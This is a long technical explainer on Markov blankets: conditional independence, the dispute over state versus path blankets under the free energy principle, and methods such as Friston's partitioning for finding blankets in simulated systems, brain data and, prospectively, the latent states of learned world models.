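# Finding Markov blankets in the latent dynamics of learned world models

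## What are Markov blankets, and what is a learned latent state?

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one part of a system from the rest, in the sense that once the blanket's values are known, the part inside carries no further information about the part outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for probabilistic networks, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston later used it to describe what separates a thing, such as a cell, from its surroundings. Several researchers have since written algorithms that search simulated physical systems for blankets to try to identify unlabelled objects or agents. One is dynamic Markov blanket detection (DMBD), which Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead published in 2025.

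In machine learning, a world model is a neural network that learns to predict how an environment will change, often in response to an agent's actions. It makes its predictions from a list of internal numbers called its latent state. If the environment contains objects, something in those numbers presumably has to represent them.

### Conditional independence and Pearl's blanket

Markov blankets are defined using conditional independence. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, call two sets of variables X and Y conditionally independent given a third set Z when P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z) for every value z with non-zero probability. This means that if you already know Z, learning X tells you nothing more about Y. For example, shoe size and reading ability are correlated across a primary school, but probably not among children of the same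 age, because age accounts for the correlation.

A Markov blanket applies this to a chosen subset of a larger collection of variables, called the target. *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables* (Liu and Liu, 2018) defines a blanket of the target as any set of other variables that, when conditioned on, makes the target independent of the rest. The set of all other variables is always a blanket, but not a useful one. A Markov boundary is therefore defined more strictly, as a blanket that has no proper subset that is also a blanket.

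A target can have more than one boundary. If two thermometers always agree, the blanket can include either one, and the other is then redundant. Liu and Liu call this information equivalence and show that a target has more than one boundary only when it occurs. Neural networks often hold the same signal in several places, so this problem can arise in them. Liu and Liu also prove that, without such redundancy, pooling the blankets of several targets and removing the targets themselves gives a blanket for the whole group. An object in a simulation usually consists of several variables, so a search for objects needs a blanket for a group of targets.

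Pearl and colleagues show that in a directed graph, where arrows run from causes to effects, a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents are enough to form a blanket. In their example, node 1 points to nodes 2 and 3, both of those point to 4, and 4 points to 5. The five nodes can be read as the season, a sprinkler, rain, wet pavement and slippery pavement. The sprinkler's blanket is then the season, the wet pavement and the rain. No arrow joins rain to the sprinkler, and the two are independent given the season. But rain belongs in the blanket because anyone who sees wet pavement and learns that it has not rained will suspect the sprinkler. In a simple chain, no child has a second parent, so the blanket of any middle link is its two neighbours.

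### Inside, outside and in between

Pearl's definition requires a target chosen in advance, but a search for things in a physical system has to discover which variables make up the thing. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) divides the whole state of the world into external, blanket and internal variables, and requires the internal and external variables to be independent given the blanket. A search algorithm has to find all three groups at once. There are 3ⁿ ways to label n variables, about 3.5 billion for n = 20, so trying them all soon becomes impractical as n grows.

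Checking a single division of the variables can be easy, at least when they follow a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The covariance matrix then fully describes how the variables vary together, and its inverse shows which pairs remain linked after accounting for all the others. According to Da Costa and colleagues, the blanket condition holds if and only if the inverse covariance matrix has a zero in every entry that pairs an internal variable with an external one.

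Take a chain s–b–z, with s external, b the blanket and z internal:

| | Inverse covariance: s | b | z | Covariance: s | b | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s** | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **b** | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **z** | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The zero entry for s and z in the left-hand matrix is enough to establish that they are independent given b. Their entry in the right-hand matrix is 0.25, a correlation of one third, so they are not independent overall. Once b is fixed, their covariance is 0.25 − (0.5 × 0.5)/1 = 0. This is because the probability density is proportional to exp(−(s² − sb + b² − bz + z²)), which has no term multiplying s by z, so for any fixed b it splits into one factor containing s and another containing z. Da Costa and colleagues work through nearly the same matrix, with +1 where this one has −1. Flipping the sign of b turns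 one matrix into the other without changing the zero.

The test can give the wrong result if a variable is missing. Without b in the data, the inverse covariance of s and z has −0.5 where the zero used to be, as if the two were directly linked. When the variables are not jointly Gaussian, a zero in the matrix rules out only a linear relation, so one needs the conditional mutual information, which measures how much X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z. It equals zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, but Liu and Liu point out that in practice it can only be estimated from data.

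Friston and his collaborators also give the blanket a direction by splitting it into sensory and active variables. Sensory variables act on the internal variables, and active variables act on the external ones, but neither influence runs in reverse. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (Hipólito, Ramstead and colleagues, 2020) describes the split in roughly these terms. For a single-celled organism, *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) assigns the cell membrane to the sensory part and the protein filaments beneath it, which can push the membrane about, to the active part. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so it cannot show which way influence runs. Finding the direction requires knowing how the system changes over time. Da Costa, in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023), now prefers to define the blanket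 itself over whole trajectories instead of momentary values.

The free energy principle is Friston's proposal that one can describe anything with a lasting Markov blanket as if it inferred the causes of its sensory states. In the chain, the expected values of s and z given b are both b/2, so the average internal state for a given b matches the best guess about the external state. Da Costa and colleagues call this correspondence a synchronisation map. It exists whenever any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also share an expected external state. If the blanket has an active part, they can also describe the system as steering back towards its usual states after a disturbance. Finding a blanket is not enough to show that a system is an agent, because even three correlated numbers, which have no beliefs, can satisfy the condition for the map. Researchers also dispute whether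 blankets belong to the system itself or only to someone's model of it.

### What a world model contains

People use the term "world model" loosely. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, separates explicit world models, which have a transition function that one can run forward, from implicit ones, whose predictive structure is spread through a larger network with no such function to query. Explicit models have an anatomy one can point to. Oh gives them four parts, where xₜ is the observation at time step t (often an image) and aₜ is the agent's action:

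- The recurrent update, hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), keeps a running summary of the past.
- The encoder, zₜ ∼ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ), compresses the new observation into a short vector, using the summary as context.
- The transition function, ẑₜ ∼ p(ẑₜ | hₜ), predicts that vector without the observation.
- The decoder, x̂ₜ ∼ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ), turns the internal numbers back into an observation.

The symbol ∼ means "drawn at random from", and this z is unrelated to the z of the Gaussian chain. A model that combines a deterministic hₜ with a random zₜ in this way is called a recurrent state-space model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) uses one in Dreamer, an agent that learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Dreamer's latent state is hₜ and zₜ joined end to end.

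The summary hₜ matters because a single image doesn't show everything. A ball that rolls behind a wall disappears from xₜ, and the model can predict its return only if hₜ retains some information about it. An earlier world model by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber also had a recurrent memory, but its encoder used only the current image. Oh considers this a weakness when the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

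While the agent is acting, the encoder computes zₜ from each new image. The model can also predict future states without the encoder by feeding the transition function's prediction back into it at each step. Given five images of a maze and a list of upcoming actions, Hafner and colleagues' model produced the next 45 frames.

Training adjusts all these parts together, using three losses. The first rewards accurate reconstruction of the observation and correct predictions of the reward and of whether the episode continues. The other two pull the encoder's output and the transition function's prediction towards each other, one by improving the prediction and the other by making the encoding easier to predict. None of the three rewards the model for keeping separate objects in separate coordinates, so a ball may have its own entries in the latent state or be spread across hundreds of them. The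 decoder doesn't force objects into separate coordinates either, since it can reconstruct the image from any arrangement that preserves the information. Some world models have no decoder, and Oh treats including one as a design choice.

The recurrent model compresses everything that has happened into hₜ, a vector of fixed length. A transformer instead keeps a sequence of tokens, vectors that may each represent a piece of an image or an action, and computes its next prediction by attention, a learned weighting over those tokens. TransDreamer and STORM, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives as examples, replace Dreamer's recurrent network with a transformer. *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single latent vector is fast to run but loses spatial detail, while token sequences capture finer structure but need more data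 and computation. The field has moved away from the recurrent design. Of the six models from 2026 in the survey's table for robotics and general-purpose use, none has a recurrent state-space model as its main technique. Anyone looking for blankets therefore has to decide what counts as the state, which is one vector per time step in Dreamer but could be the latest tokens or the entire sequence that attention can reach in a transformer.

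### Why look for boundaries inside a model

Much of the interest from AI safety comes from discussions on the forum LessWrong, and it starts from the problem that a machine cannot follow a rule about respecting persons if it cannot locate a person among its variables. Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, defined the boundary of a living system as an approximate Markov blanket with an active and a passive side. He measured leaks across it by conditional mutual information, calling inward leaks infiltration and outward ones exfiltration. Chris Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, proposed defining a violation of a person's boundary as infiltration across that person's blanket. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), Lakin and the safety researcher davidad (David Dalrymple) agreed that locating and protecting the important boundaries would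 deliver much of what "safety" should mean, though some things, such as clean air and water, would need their own rules. Monitoring is another reason to look for blankets. Gunnar Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, wants to detect agents in unlabelled data, including distributed ones that look nothing like a body, because missing an agent is more dangerous than detecting one that isn't there.

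Better detection would not fix all of the programme's problems. For example, davidad points out that a machine that prevented every cut to the skin would stop surgeons from operating, so there must also be some protocol for consent. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* describes davidad's plan as encoding boundaries at various levels of an AI's world model, which would cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, since cancer happens inside the blanket. The same post argues that no finite list of prohibitions would secure humanity's survival, and that obeying such a list could even lead to dystopia.

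Still, none of these rules can be applied until the blankets are found. Lakin asked how an AI system would find them and tentatively suggested causal discovery, which means inferring cause and effect from data. Commenters on Lakin's post raised the example of a jumping grasshopper, which occupies different locations as it moves, so no fixed set of locations can be its blanket. DMBD addresses this by letting each element's label change over time. Zarncke adds that every real boundary leaks, so a workable method has to tolerate a little remaining dependence between inside and outside.

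A trained world model seems like a convenient place to look for Markov blankets, because researchers can record every number in it, rerun it at will and alter its state to see what follows. davidad has suggested that identifying entities with boundaries could be a layer of interpretation on top of a world model whose basic vocabulary does not include them. However, methods that find blankets among simulated particles may not work on latent variables, because each particle has its own position and velocity, while a latent variable does not necessarily belong to any one object.

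## When does a changing system have a Markov blanket?

The previous section described the Gaussian chain only by its correlations. In a simulated physical system, equations of motion also specify how the variables affect one another. Even if the inside and outside of a cell affect each other only through the membrane, the membrane is often not a Markov blanket, at least in the sense meant in most work on the free energy principle. Researchers have argued since 2020 about how much this matters.

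### Coupling, states and paths

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* divides a system into external variables η, sensory variables σ, active variables α and internal variables μ, and gives each group an equation of motion:

- dη/dt = f_η(η, σ, α) + noise
- dσ/dt = f_σ(η, σ, α) + noise
- dα/dt = f_α(σ, α, μ) + noise
- dμ/dt = f_μ(σ, α, μ) + noise

Each f is an average rate of change, and the four noise terms are independent. The first two equations omit the internal variables and the last two omit the external variables, so the internal and external variables can influence each other only through σ and α, which together make up the blanket. Friston and his collaborators call this division a "particular partition" because it picks out a particle.

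In a sparsely coupled system, each variable's rate of change depends directly on only some of the others. The missing dependencies appear as zeros in the Jacobian, the matrix of how strongly each variable's rate of change responds to each variable. Sparse coupling describes a mechanism and involves no probabilities, but two claims about probability might follow from it.

A changing system can have a Markov blanket in two senses. It has a state blanket if, at a given moment, the internal variables are independent of the external variables given the blanket variables σ and α. People usually apply this condition to a system at steady state, when the variables keep changing but their probability distribution does not. The system has a path blanket if the whole trajectory of the internal variables is independent of the whole trajectory of the external variables, given the whole trajectory of the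 blanket.

### A chain with no state blanket

Take the chain from the previous section, with s external, b the blanket and z internal, but let influence run only one way:

- ds/dt = −s + noise
- db/dt = s − b + noise
- dz/dt = b − z + noise

Each variable decays at rate 1 and drives the next with strength 1. The noise has covariance 2I, so it is equally strong in each variable and independent between them. The coupling is sparse, since s and z have no direct effect on each other.

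A stable linear system like this settles into a Gaussian distribution. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, give the equation for its covariance matrix Σ, which with this noise is JΣ + ΣJᵀ + 2I = 0, where J is the Jacobian. Solving it one entry at a time gives:

| | s | b | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **s** | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **b** | 1/2 | 3/2 | 7/8 |
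| **z** | 1/4 | 7/8 | 15/8 |

The covariance of s and z given b is 1/4 − (1/2 × 7/8)/(3/2) = 1/4 − 7/24 = −1/24. It isn't zero, so b is not a state blanket.

The minus sign arises because z lags behind b. Suppose b has a known value and s is high. Then s has probably been pushing b upwards, so b was probably lower a moment ago, and z is probably low too. The present value of b doesn't determine its past values, on which z depends.

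This leak is a correlation of about −0.04, small enough that a standard significance test would need roughly 5,000 independent samples to have a good chance of detecting it. Its size depends on the coupling. If each variable drives the next with strength c, the conditional covariance is −c⁴/(16 + 8c²), and the remaining correlation is about −0.003 when c is 1/2 and −0.21 when c is 2. The leak is also larger if b drives both of the others with strength 1. Both s and z then lag behind b, so both depend on its past values, and their correlation given the present b is 0.2.

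If influence instead runs both ways, s and b drive each other with strength 1, and so do b and z. Each variable now decays at rate 2, because at rate 1 the feedback would make the system grow without bound. The Jacobian is now symmetric, and Aguilera and colleagues point out that Σ then equals −J⁻¹ times the noise strength, which is 1 here. The inverse covariance matrix is therefore −J, so it has a zero for every pair of variables with no direct coupling. This matrix is the same as the one in the previous section's example, where the zero showed that b was a blanket.

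### Conditioning on the history

The one-way chain fails because a single reading of b leaves out b's past, so the obvious remedy is to condition on the past as well. Solving the third equation over a stretch of time of length T gives

z(t) = e^(−T) z(t−T) + ∫ e^(−(t−u)) b(u) du + z's own accumulated noise,

where the integral runs from t−T to t. There is no s on the right-hand side. For someone who knows the path of b over that stretch, s can add information only through the starting value z(t−T), and after five units of time less than 1% of that value is left. Strictly, then, b is a path blanket given the starting values, or given a long enough history that they no longer matter.

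The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps. In the one-way chain, each step in s depends only on s, each step in b depends on s and b, and each step in z depends on b and z. If the path of b is fixed, the product splits into one factor containing s and another containing z. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* uses a continuous-time version of this argument for the full partition. This version does not require a steady state, so it can also apply to systems that grow, move or eventually break down.

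For b to be a Markov blanket between s and z, the noise in each of the three must be independent. If the same noise affects both s and z, their paths will be correlated even given the path of b. Noise shared between b and z also breaks the blanket, though less obviously. If you know the paths of both b and s, you can subtract the effect of s on b and recover the noise in b, which carries information about z. In a simulation, the programmer can make the noise independent, but in recorded data, an unrecorded variable that affects both sides looks just like shared noise.

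The symmetric chain has the opposite problem. Conditioning on the path of b does not separate s from z, because both drive b. If b rose faster than expected while s was low, then z was probably high. The movement of b plays the same role as the wet pavement in the sprinkler and rain example. The particular partition avoids this problem because no blanket variable responds to both sides. External variables can drive only the sensory part, and internal variables only the active part.

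| System | Covariance of s and z given b now | State blanket? | Path blanket? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain, s → b → z | −1/24 | No | Yes |
| Common driver, s ← b → z | 1/4 | No | Yes |
| Symmetric chain, s ↔ b ↔ z | 0 | Yes | No |

So neither kind of blanket implies the other. Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl drew the same distinction in their 2022 commentary *Embracing sensorimotor history*, calling the two kinds time-synchronous and time-unrolled. They argued that we rarely have reason to expect internal and external variables to be independent given the present sensory and active variables, but that under mild assumptions they are independent given the history of those variables.

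"Unrolling" a graph means drawing a new copy of every variable for each time step, with arrows running only forwards in time. Pearl's rules for graphs then apply. In the unrolled one-way chain, an early copy of s leads to the present s along one route and to the present z along another, which passes through an earlier copy of b. Conditioning on that earlier b blocks the connection between the present s and z, but conditioning on the present b alone does not, because it lies on neither route.

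### The first objection and Friston's reply

*A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) sets out a theory of every "thing" distinguishable from other things. For Friston, something exists only if its internal states are statistically separable from the states outside it, which requires a Markov blanket. The monograph starts from equations of motion, so it needs a step from those equations to statistical independence.

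In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) objected that Friston's 2013 account defined the blanket through the equations of motion, while later papers defined it through the steady-state distribution, and that nobody had established how the two were related. They wrote that Friston, in an appendix to his 2019 monograph, claims the first definition implies the second. They constructed linear systems that satisfy the first definition but not the second, and others that satisfy only the second. In systems of the latter kind, internal and external variables can act on each other directly and still pass a test of conditional independence at steady state.

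Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that this was "generally true". They argued that the principle applies only to systems that meet both conditions at once, and accepted that early versions had not made this explicit. They also noted that the usual rule, which defines a variable's blanket as its parents, its children and its children's other parents, does not apply directly to the couplings of a dynamical system.

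The reply then looked for equations of motion that satisfy both conditions. Its argument depends on solenoidal flow, one of the two parts of a system's average motion at steady state. The other part moves the system towards more probable states, counteracting the spreading effect of the noise. Solenoidal flow circulates among equally probable states, like a marble circling the inside of a bowl at a constant height. A matrix Q describes how this circulation links each pair of variables. Q is zero in the symmetric chain, but one-way influence produces circulation.

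Biehl and colleagues had shown that if Q contains no links between different groups of variables, apart from one between sensory and active variables, then sensory variables cannot directly influence internal ones. They doubted that "sensory" was still a sensible name for them. Friston and colleagues instead allowed circulation between external and sensory variables, and between internal and active ones, but not between these two pairs. This lets sensory variables directly influence internal ones again. But with one variable of each kind and equal noise, it also requires the sensory and active variables to drive each other equally strongly.

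The critics arguably had the stronger case, since Friston and colleagues kept the principle by giving up the general claim that sparse coupling is enough for a Markov blanket. The exchange left open how many systems satisfy the extra conditions.

### How rare are state blankets?

Aguilera and colleagues tried to answer that question for linear systems with weak coupling. They expanded the inverse covariance in powers of the coupling strength and examined the entries linking internal to external variables. To first order these entries are zero, so very weakly coupled systems have approximate state blankets. At second order they contain the product of two coupling strengths, one for a blanket variable's influence on the outside and one for the same variable's influence on the inside. This term comes from the common driver in the table above, which the partition permits. It disappears only if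 it cancels with other terms or if one of the two influences is absent.

They concluded that state blankets exist only in a narrow range of parameters. The main exception that holds under strong coupling is perfect symmetry, which they consider a poor description of living things because living things interact asymmetrically with their surroundings. They also objected that, even where a blanket exists, the free energy principle describes a system's average motion given the blanket's present state, which leaves out the history that brought the system there. In their simulations, a variable that followed this average motion drifted away from the true variable even when the noise was tiny.

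Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agreed that sparse coupling does not guarantee a state blanket and worked out exactly when it provides one. Write H for the inverse covariance. If the internal variable has no direct effect on the external one, the two are independent given the rest if and only if the products Q_ηi H_iμ, added up over every variable i except η itself, come to zero. For the one-way chain, the sum has two terms:

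Q_sb H_bz + Q_sz H_zz = 24/109 − 20/109 = 4/109.

The terms nearly cancel, so the leak is small but not zero. In the symmetric chain, every entry of Q is zero, so the sum is zero too.

Heins and Da Costa argued that whether such cancellations are rare depends on which systems one expects to encounter. If interactions are local, as between neighbouring particles, Q and H might both be mostly zeros, and the sum would usually vanish. However, local coupling does not by itself make Q local. In the one-way chain, s and z do not interact directly, yet Q_sz is −1/4. Heins and Da Costa left it to future work to check whether realistic models meet their conditions.

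### Do large systems have blankets?

According to the sparse coupling conjecture, two variables in a large, nonlinear system with a steady state are conditionally independent whenever at least one of them has no direct effect on the other. The one-way chain breaks this rule, but it falls outside the conjecture's scope because it has only three variables and its equations are linear.

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, proved a weaker version. Heins and Da Costa's sum, here called the blanket index, is divided by its largest possible value, and a system has a weak blanket if this ratio is small. For one pair of variables in a system of n, the probability that the ratio exceeds ε is less than 2e^(−(n−1)ε²/2). With 1,000 variables and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 1.4%. A bound covering every pair among 300 internal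 and 300 external variables would be useless at this size, because it adds up 90,000 such probabilities. With 10,000 variables, the combined bound is negligible even for millions of pairs.

The theorem has two limitations. It assumes that the products in the sum are independent and average to zero, which Sakthivadivel justifies by appealing to systems with widely separated timescales. It also bounds the index only relative to its maximum, which grows with n. A sum of n random terms of fixed size typically grows like √n, so the ratio can shrink while the sum itself gets larger, and the sum determines whether the inverse covariance has a zero. Sakthivadivel acknowledges that the result concerns relative blanketedness, so a search can't rely on it to assume that a given boundary in a large system screens off its inside.

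*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) is more optimistic about the same theorem. It treats Aguilera and colleagues' examples as small, linear edge cases and argues that nearly all physical systems have blankets, since even a teaspoon of water contains about 10²³ molecules. But the paper acknowledges in a footnote that the boundary is not strictly a Markov blanket in some of the more interesting cases. Having many molecules also doesn't guarantee that their couplings meet the theorem's assumptions.

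Nonlinear systems can also lack state blankets. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Heins and others, 2022) examined a pair of coupled Lorenz systems, which are chaotic, and an Ising model, a network of two-valued units that influence one another. Sparse connections did not guarantee a state blanket in either. The further the Ising model was from equilibrium, the further it tended to be from having a state blanket. The paper deliberately did not examine path blankets.

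Several defenders of the free energy principle have since put more weight on paths. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) granted that Aguilera and colleagues' derivations were largely correct and that the state-based version of the principle suits some simple systems badly, but conjectured that a path-based version would restore its explanatory power. Paths do meet the objection on the narrower question of whether a boundary exists, because the path blanket follows from the couplings and the independent noise without any condition on Q. This does not settle whether the system inside the boundary is inferring anything.

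### Which blanket an algorithm should test for

An algorithm that looks for objects in a moving system should test for a path blanket. A test that checks each moment separately would reject the one-way chain and the common driver, although nothing crosses either boundary except through b. It could also accept a system from Biehl and colleagues in which the inside and outside act on each other directly.

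If the recorded variables contain everything needed to predict the next step, the algorithm can test one step at a time instead of whole trajectories. It must check that the next internal state does not depend on the present external state once the present internal and blanket states are known, and that the next external state does not depend on the present internal state once the present external and blanket states are known. It must also check that no blanket variable responds to both sides, and that the leftover noise in the sensory and external variables is independent of that in the active and internal variables. If all these conditions hold, the probability of the trajectory factorizes as it did for the chain. The steps must be short, because an influence can pass through the blanket within one long step and look like a direct coupling.

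If some variables are missing, the test needs more than one step of the blanket's history. The number of steps depends on how quickly the influence of the past fades, and longer histories need more data. State blankets are still useful when the data are snapshots with no order in time, but we can then infer little from them about which variables act on which.

Beck and Ramstead's *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) assumes that a system's low-dimensional dynamics have a Markov blanket, then searches for the best division into inside, blanket and outside. The algorithm will therefore return a division even for a system with no blanket, so a separate test is needed to check whether the inside and outside are independent given the proposed blanket.

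## How can a blanket be found from couplings or correlations?

Statisticians have good algorithms for finding the blanket of a chosen variable. Dividing a whole system without a chosen variable is harder.

For a chosen target, trying every subset of the other variables would take time exponential in their number. *Markov Blanket Discovery using Minimum Message Length* (Li, Korb and Allison, 2021) traces many of the faster methods to a 1999 algorithm by Dimitris Margaritis and Sebastian Thrun, usually called grow-shrink. Its growing phase adds any variable that still depends on the target given the candidates so far. If the target is the sprinkler from the wet pavement example, this phase might add slippery pavement first, then the season, wet pavement and rain. The shrinking phase removes redundant variables, in this case slippery pavement, which adds no information about the sprinkler once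 wet pavement is in the set. Later versions add the strongest dependencies first, or search separately for the target's direct neighbours and for its children's other parents. Other methods score whole candidate blankets, or fit a predictive model such as a decision tree and keep the variables it uses. These algorithms are useful for feature selection, since a blanket contains everything that helps to predict the target. Running one on every variable gives a blanket for each, but it doesn't show which variables belong together as an object.

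### The primordial soup

Karl Friston's method starts from couplings instead of correlations. In a simulation, the programmer knows which variables enter each equation of motion, so the couplings don't have to be estimated. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) tried the method on a "primordial soup" of 128 simulated molecules. Each molecule moves in two dimensions and has three "electrochemical" variables that follow the chaotic Lorenz equations. Molecules affect one another only within a distance of one unit. They repel strongly at close range, and a weaker force attracts them when their electrochemical states agree. A pull towards the centre keeps them from drifting away.

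Friston ran the soup for 2,048 simulated seconds and then looked for a blanket in four steps:

1. Build an adjacency matrix A, with a 1 wherever one molecule came close enough to influence another at any time in the last 256 seconds.
2. Compute B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA. The first two terms mark each molecule's parents and children, and the third marks pairs that share a child. A row of B therefore lists everything that Pearl's rule would put in that molecule's blanket.
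3. Find the principal eigenvector of B, which scores each molecule by how densely it connects to other well-connected molecules. Call the eight highest-scoring molecules internal.
4. Use B to read off the blanket of those eight. Blanket molecules that no external molecule influences are active, and the rest are sensory.

The result looked rather like a cell. The internal molecules sat close together, with active molecules around them and sensory molecules further out, much as protein filaments lie beneath a cell membrane. But the blanket was large. Friston counted 82 external molecules, which leaves 38 blanket molecules around eight internal ones.

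He then tested whether the internal molecules carried information about the external ones. As a control, he repeated the analysis with the external motion reversed in time. The internal states predicted the motion of five external molecules better than they predicted any molecule in the control. In another experiment, he stopped the active, sensory or internal molecules from electrochemically influencing their neighbours, and in each case the structure fell apart within 512 seconds.

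Neither experiment tests the blanket itself. Testing it would require showing that the internal states stop helping to predict the external ones once the blanket's history is known, but the prediction experiment left the blanket out. Friston also reports that he made a third of the molecules unable to influence others electrochemically, and that none of these ever turned out to be internal. The scoring probably explains some of this, because a molecule with no children cannot share one with another molecule and so gets a lower score.

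### Seven elements in a line

A smaller example makes it easier to see what the rule does. Take seven elements in a line, each coupled in both directions to its immediate neighbours, and make element 4 internal:

1 ↔ 2 ↔ 3 ↔ 4 ↔ 5 ↔ 6 ↔ 7

Elements 3 and 5 are each both a parent and a child of element 4. Element 2 is another parent of 3, and element 6 is another parent of 5, so the parents-children-coparents rule gives the blanket {2, 3, 5, 6} and leaves 1 and 7 outside. Counting only direct couplings would give {3, 5}, since no other element is coupled to element 4.

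Both answers can be right, depending on the kind of blanket. If the couplings are symmetric and the noise is equal and independent, {3, 5} is a state blanket, as b was in the symmetric chain. But it is not a path blanket, because element 3 responds to both 2 and 4. Adding 2 and 6 solves this. Elements 3 and 5 then don't respond to any external element, and elements 2 and 6 don't respond to any internal one, as a particular partition requires.

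If the two directions of a coupling differ in strength, neither {3, 5} nor {2, 3, 5, 6} is necessarily a state blanket, because sparse coupling is not enough to guarantee one, as Heins and Da Costa showed. The parents-children-coparents rule does find path blankets if the noise is independent, because Pearl's rules apply to the graph unrolled in time.

The line also helps explain why the soup looked like a cell. If an internal element influences a blanket element, the rule also puts the blanket element's other parents in the blanket, so the blanket element cannot respond to anything external. With two-way coupling, the blanket elements next to the internal ones are therefore always active, and any sensory elements lie further out. The soup's "cytoskeleton" is at least mostly a consequence of the rule, and almost any dense cluster of elements with two-way couplings would have one.

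The result also depends on the number of internal elements chosen. On the line, the eigenvector scores are proportional to 0.38, 0.71, 0.92, 1, 0.92, 0.71 and 0.38, so a single internal element would be element 4. With three, the internal set is {3, 4, 5} and its blanket is {1, 2, 6, 7}, which leaves no external elements. Friston chose eight for the soup, but the couplings don't require that number.

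### Dividing the whole system

The 2013 method finds one blanket and treats everything else as external. Friston's 2019 monograph extends it to divide an entire system into particles, each made up of some internal states and their blanket. The new procedure can start from individual variables instead of whole molecules:

1. Compute the Jacobian, averaged over a stretch of the simulation, and record which variables influence which in an adjacency matrix.
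2. From the adjacency matrix, form B as before and also the graph Laplacian. In its basic form, this matrix has each variable's number of couplings on the diagonal and −1 for every coupled pair.
3. Choose as the seed the variable with the largest entry on the Laplacian's diagonal, which is the one with the most couplings.
4. Add the variables whose coupling to the seed exceeds a threshold. Together with the seed, these are the internal states.
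5. Use B to read off their blanket, and set the internal states and blanket aside as one particle.
6. Repeat with the remaining variables until each belongs to a particle.

The procedure can then run again at a coarser scale. It drops the internal states, since particles affect one another only through their blankets, and summarises each blanket by a few weighted mixtures of its variables. These mixtures are eigenvectors of the blanket's own Jacobian. The procedure keeps those that decay slowly as the variables for the next round and treats those that decay quickly as noise.

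Friston applied this to the soup, which has 896 variables, or seven per molecule. The first round gave 128 particles, which correspond to the molecules. The second gave 18, of which five had internal states, and the third gave two, of which one did. The match with the molecules is encouraging, but Friston had built each molecule with one internal variable and had told the procedure to use one internal state per particle in that round. He also set the number by hand for the next two rounds, at four and one, instead of letting a threshold decide it.

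Such choices strongly affect the result in the line of seven. Elements 2 to 6 have two couplings each, so all five tie for the role of seed, and something arbitrary, such as their order in the data file, has to break the tie.

| Choice | Internal | Blanket | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 4, high threshold for joining it | 4 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 7 |
| Seed 4, low threshold for joining it | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 6, 7 | none |
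| Seed 2, high threshold for joining it | 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Seed 4, high threshold, with couplings 2–3 and 5–6 ignored as too weak | 4 | 3, 5 | 1, 2, 6, 7 |

The division into particles depends on the seed. Starting from element 4 puts elements 2 to 6 in one particle and leaves 1 and 7 as separate particles. Starting from element 2 divides the same line into {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7}.

The last row involves a different threshold. Couplings estimated from data are rarely exactly zero, so the analyst has to decide how weak a coupling must be to count as absent. Suppose the 2–3 and 5–6 couplings are a tenth as strong as the others. A threshold below that strength keeps the line whole, while a threshold between the two strengths breaks it into {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6, 7}. In a nonlinear system, a coupling can also appear or disappear over time, as it does when two molecules drift apart,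 so the result also depends on the length of the time window.

Friston acknowledges in the monograph that this is one of many ways to form a partition, and that any system has a large number of possible partitions. In 2013 he had conjectured that living things might have the blankets with the least entropy, meaning those whose states vary least. But he recognised that low entropy could not be enough to distinguish living things, because a petrified stone has low entropy too. The 2019 procedure does not use this criterion.

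### A brain divided into particles

Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2021), in *Parcels and particles*, applied the procedure to functional MRI scans of one person, taken every 3.22 seconds while the person watched moving dots, stationary dots or a fixed point. They reduced the scans to 1,024 signals, each summarising the tissue within about 4 mm of one location.

Since nobody knows the brain's equations of motion, they estimated the Jacobian by fitting a linear model of how the signals drive one another. They ruled out couplings longer than 32 mm, measuring distance as if one hemisphere were folded onto the other, so that matching regions on the two sides counted as close together. They then removed a coupling, in both directions at once, if the model scored better without it. This pruning removed nearly 60% of the couplings.

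The procedure grouped the 1,024 states into 57 particles, then five, then one. The 57 were roughly the size of the areas that anatomists distinguish by cell structure, and the five corresponded roughly to the brain's lobes. Activity also slowed at coarser scales, with typical time constants rising from about one second to about ten.

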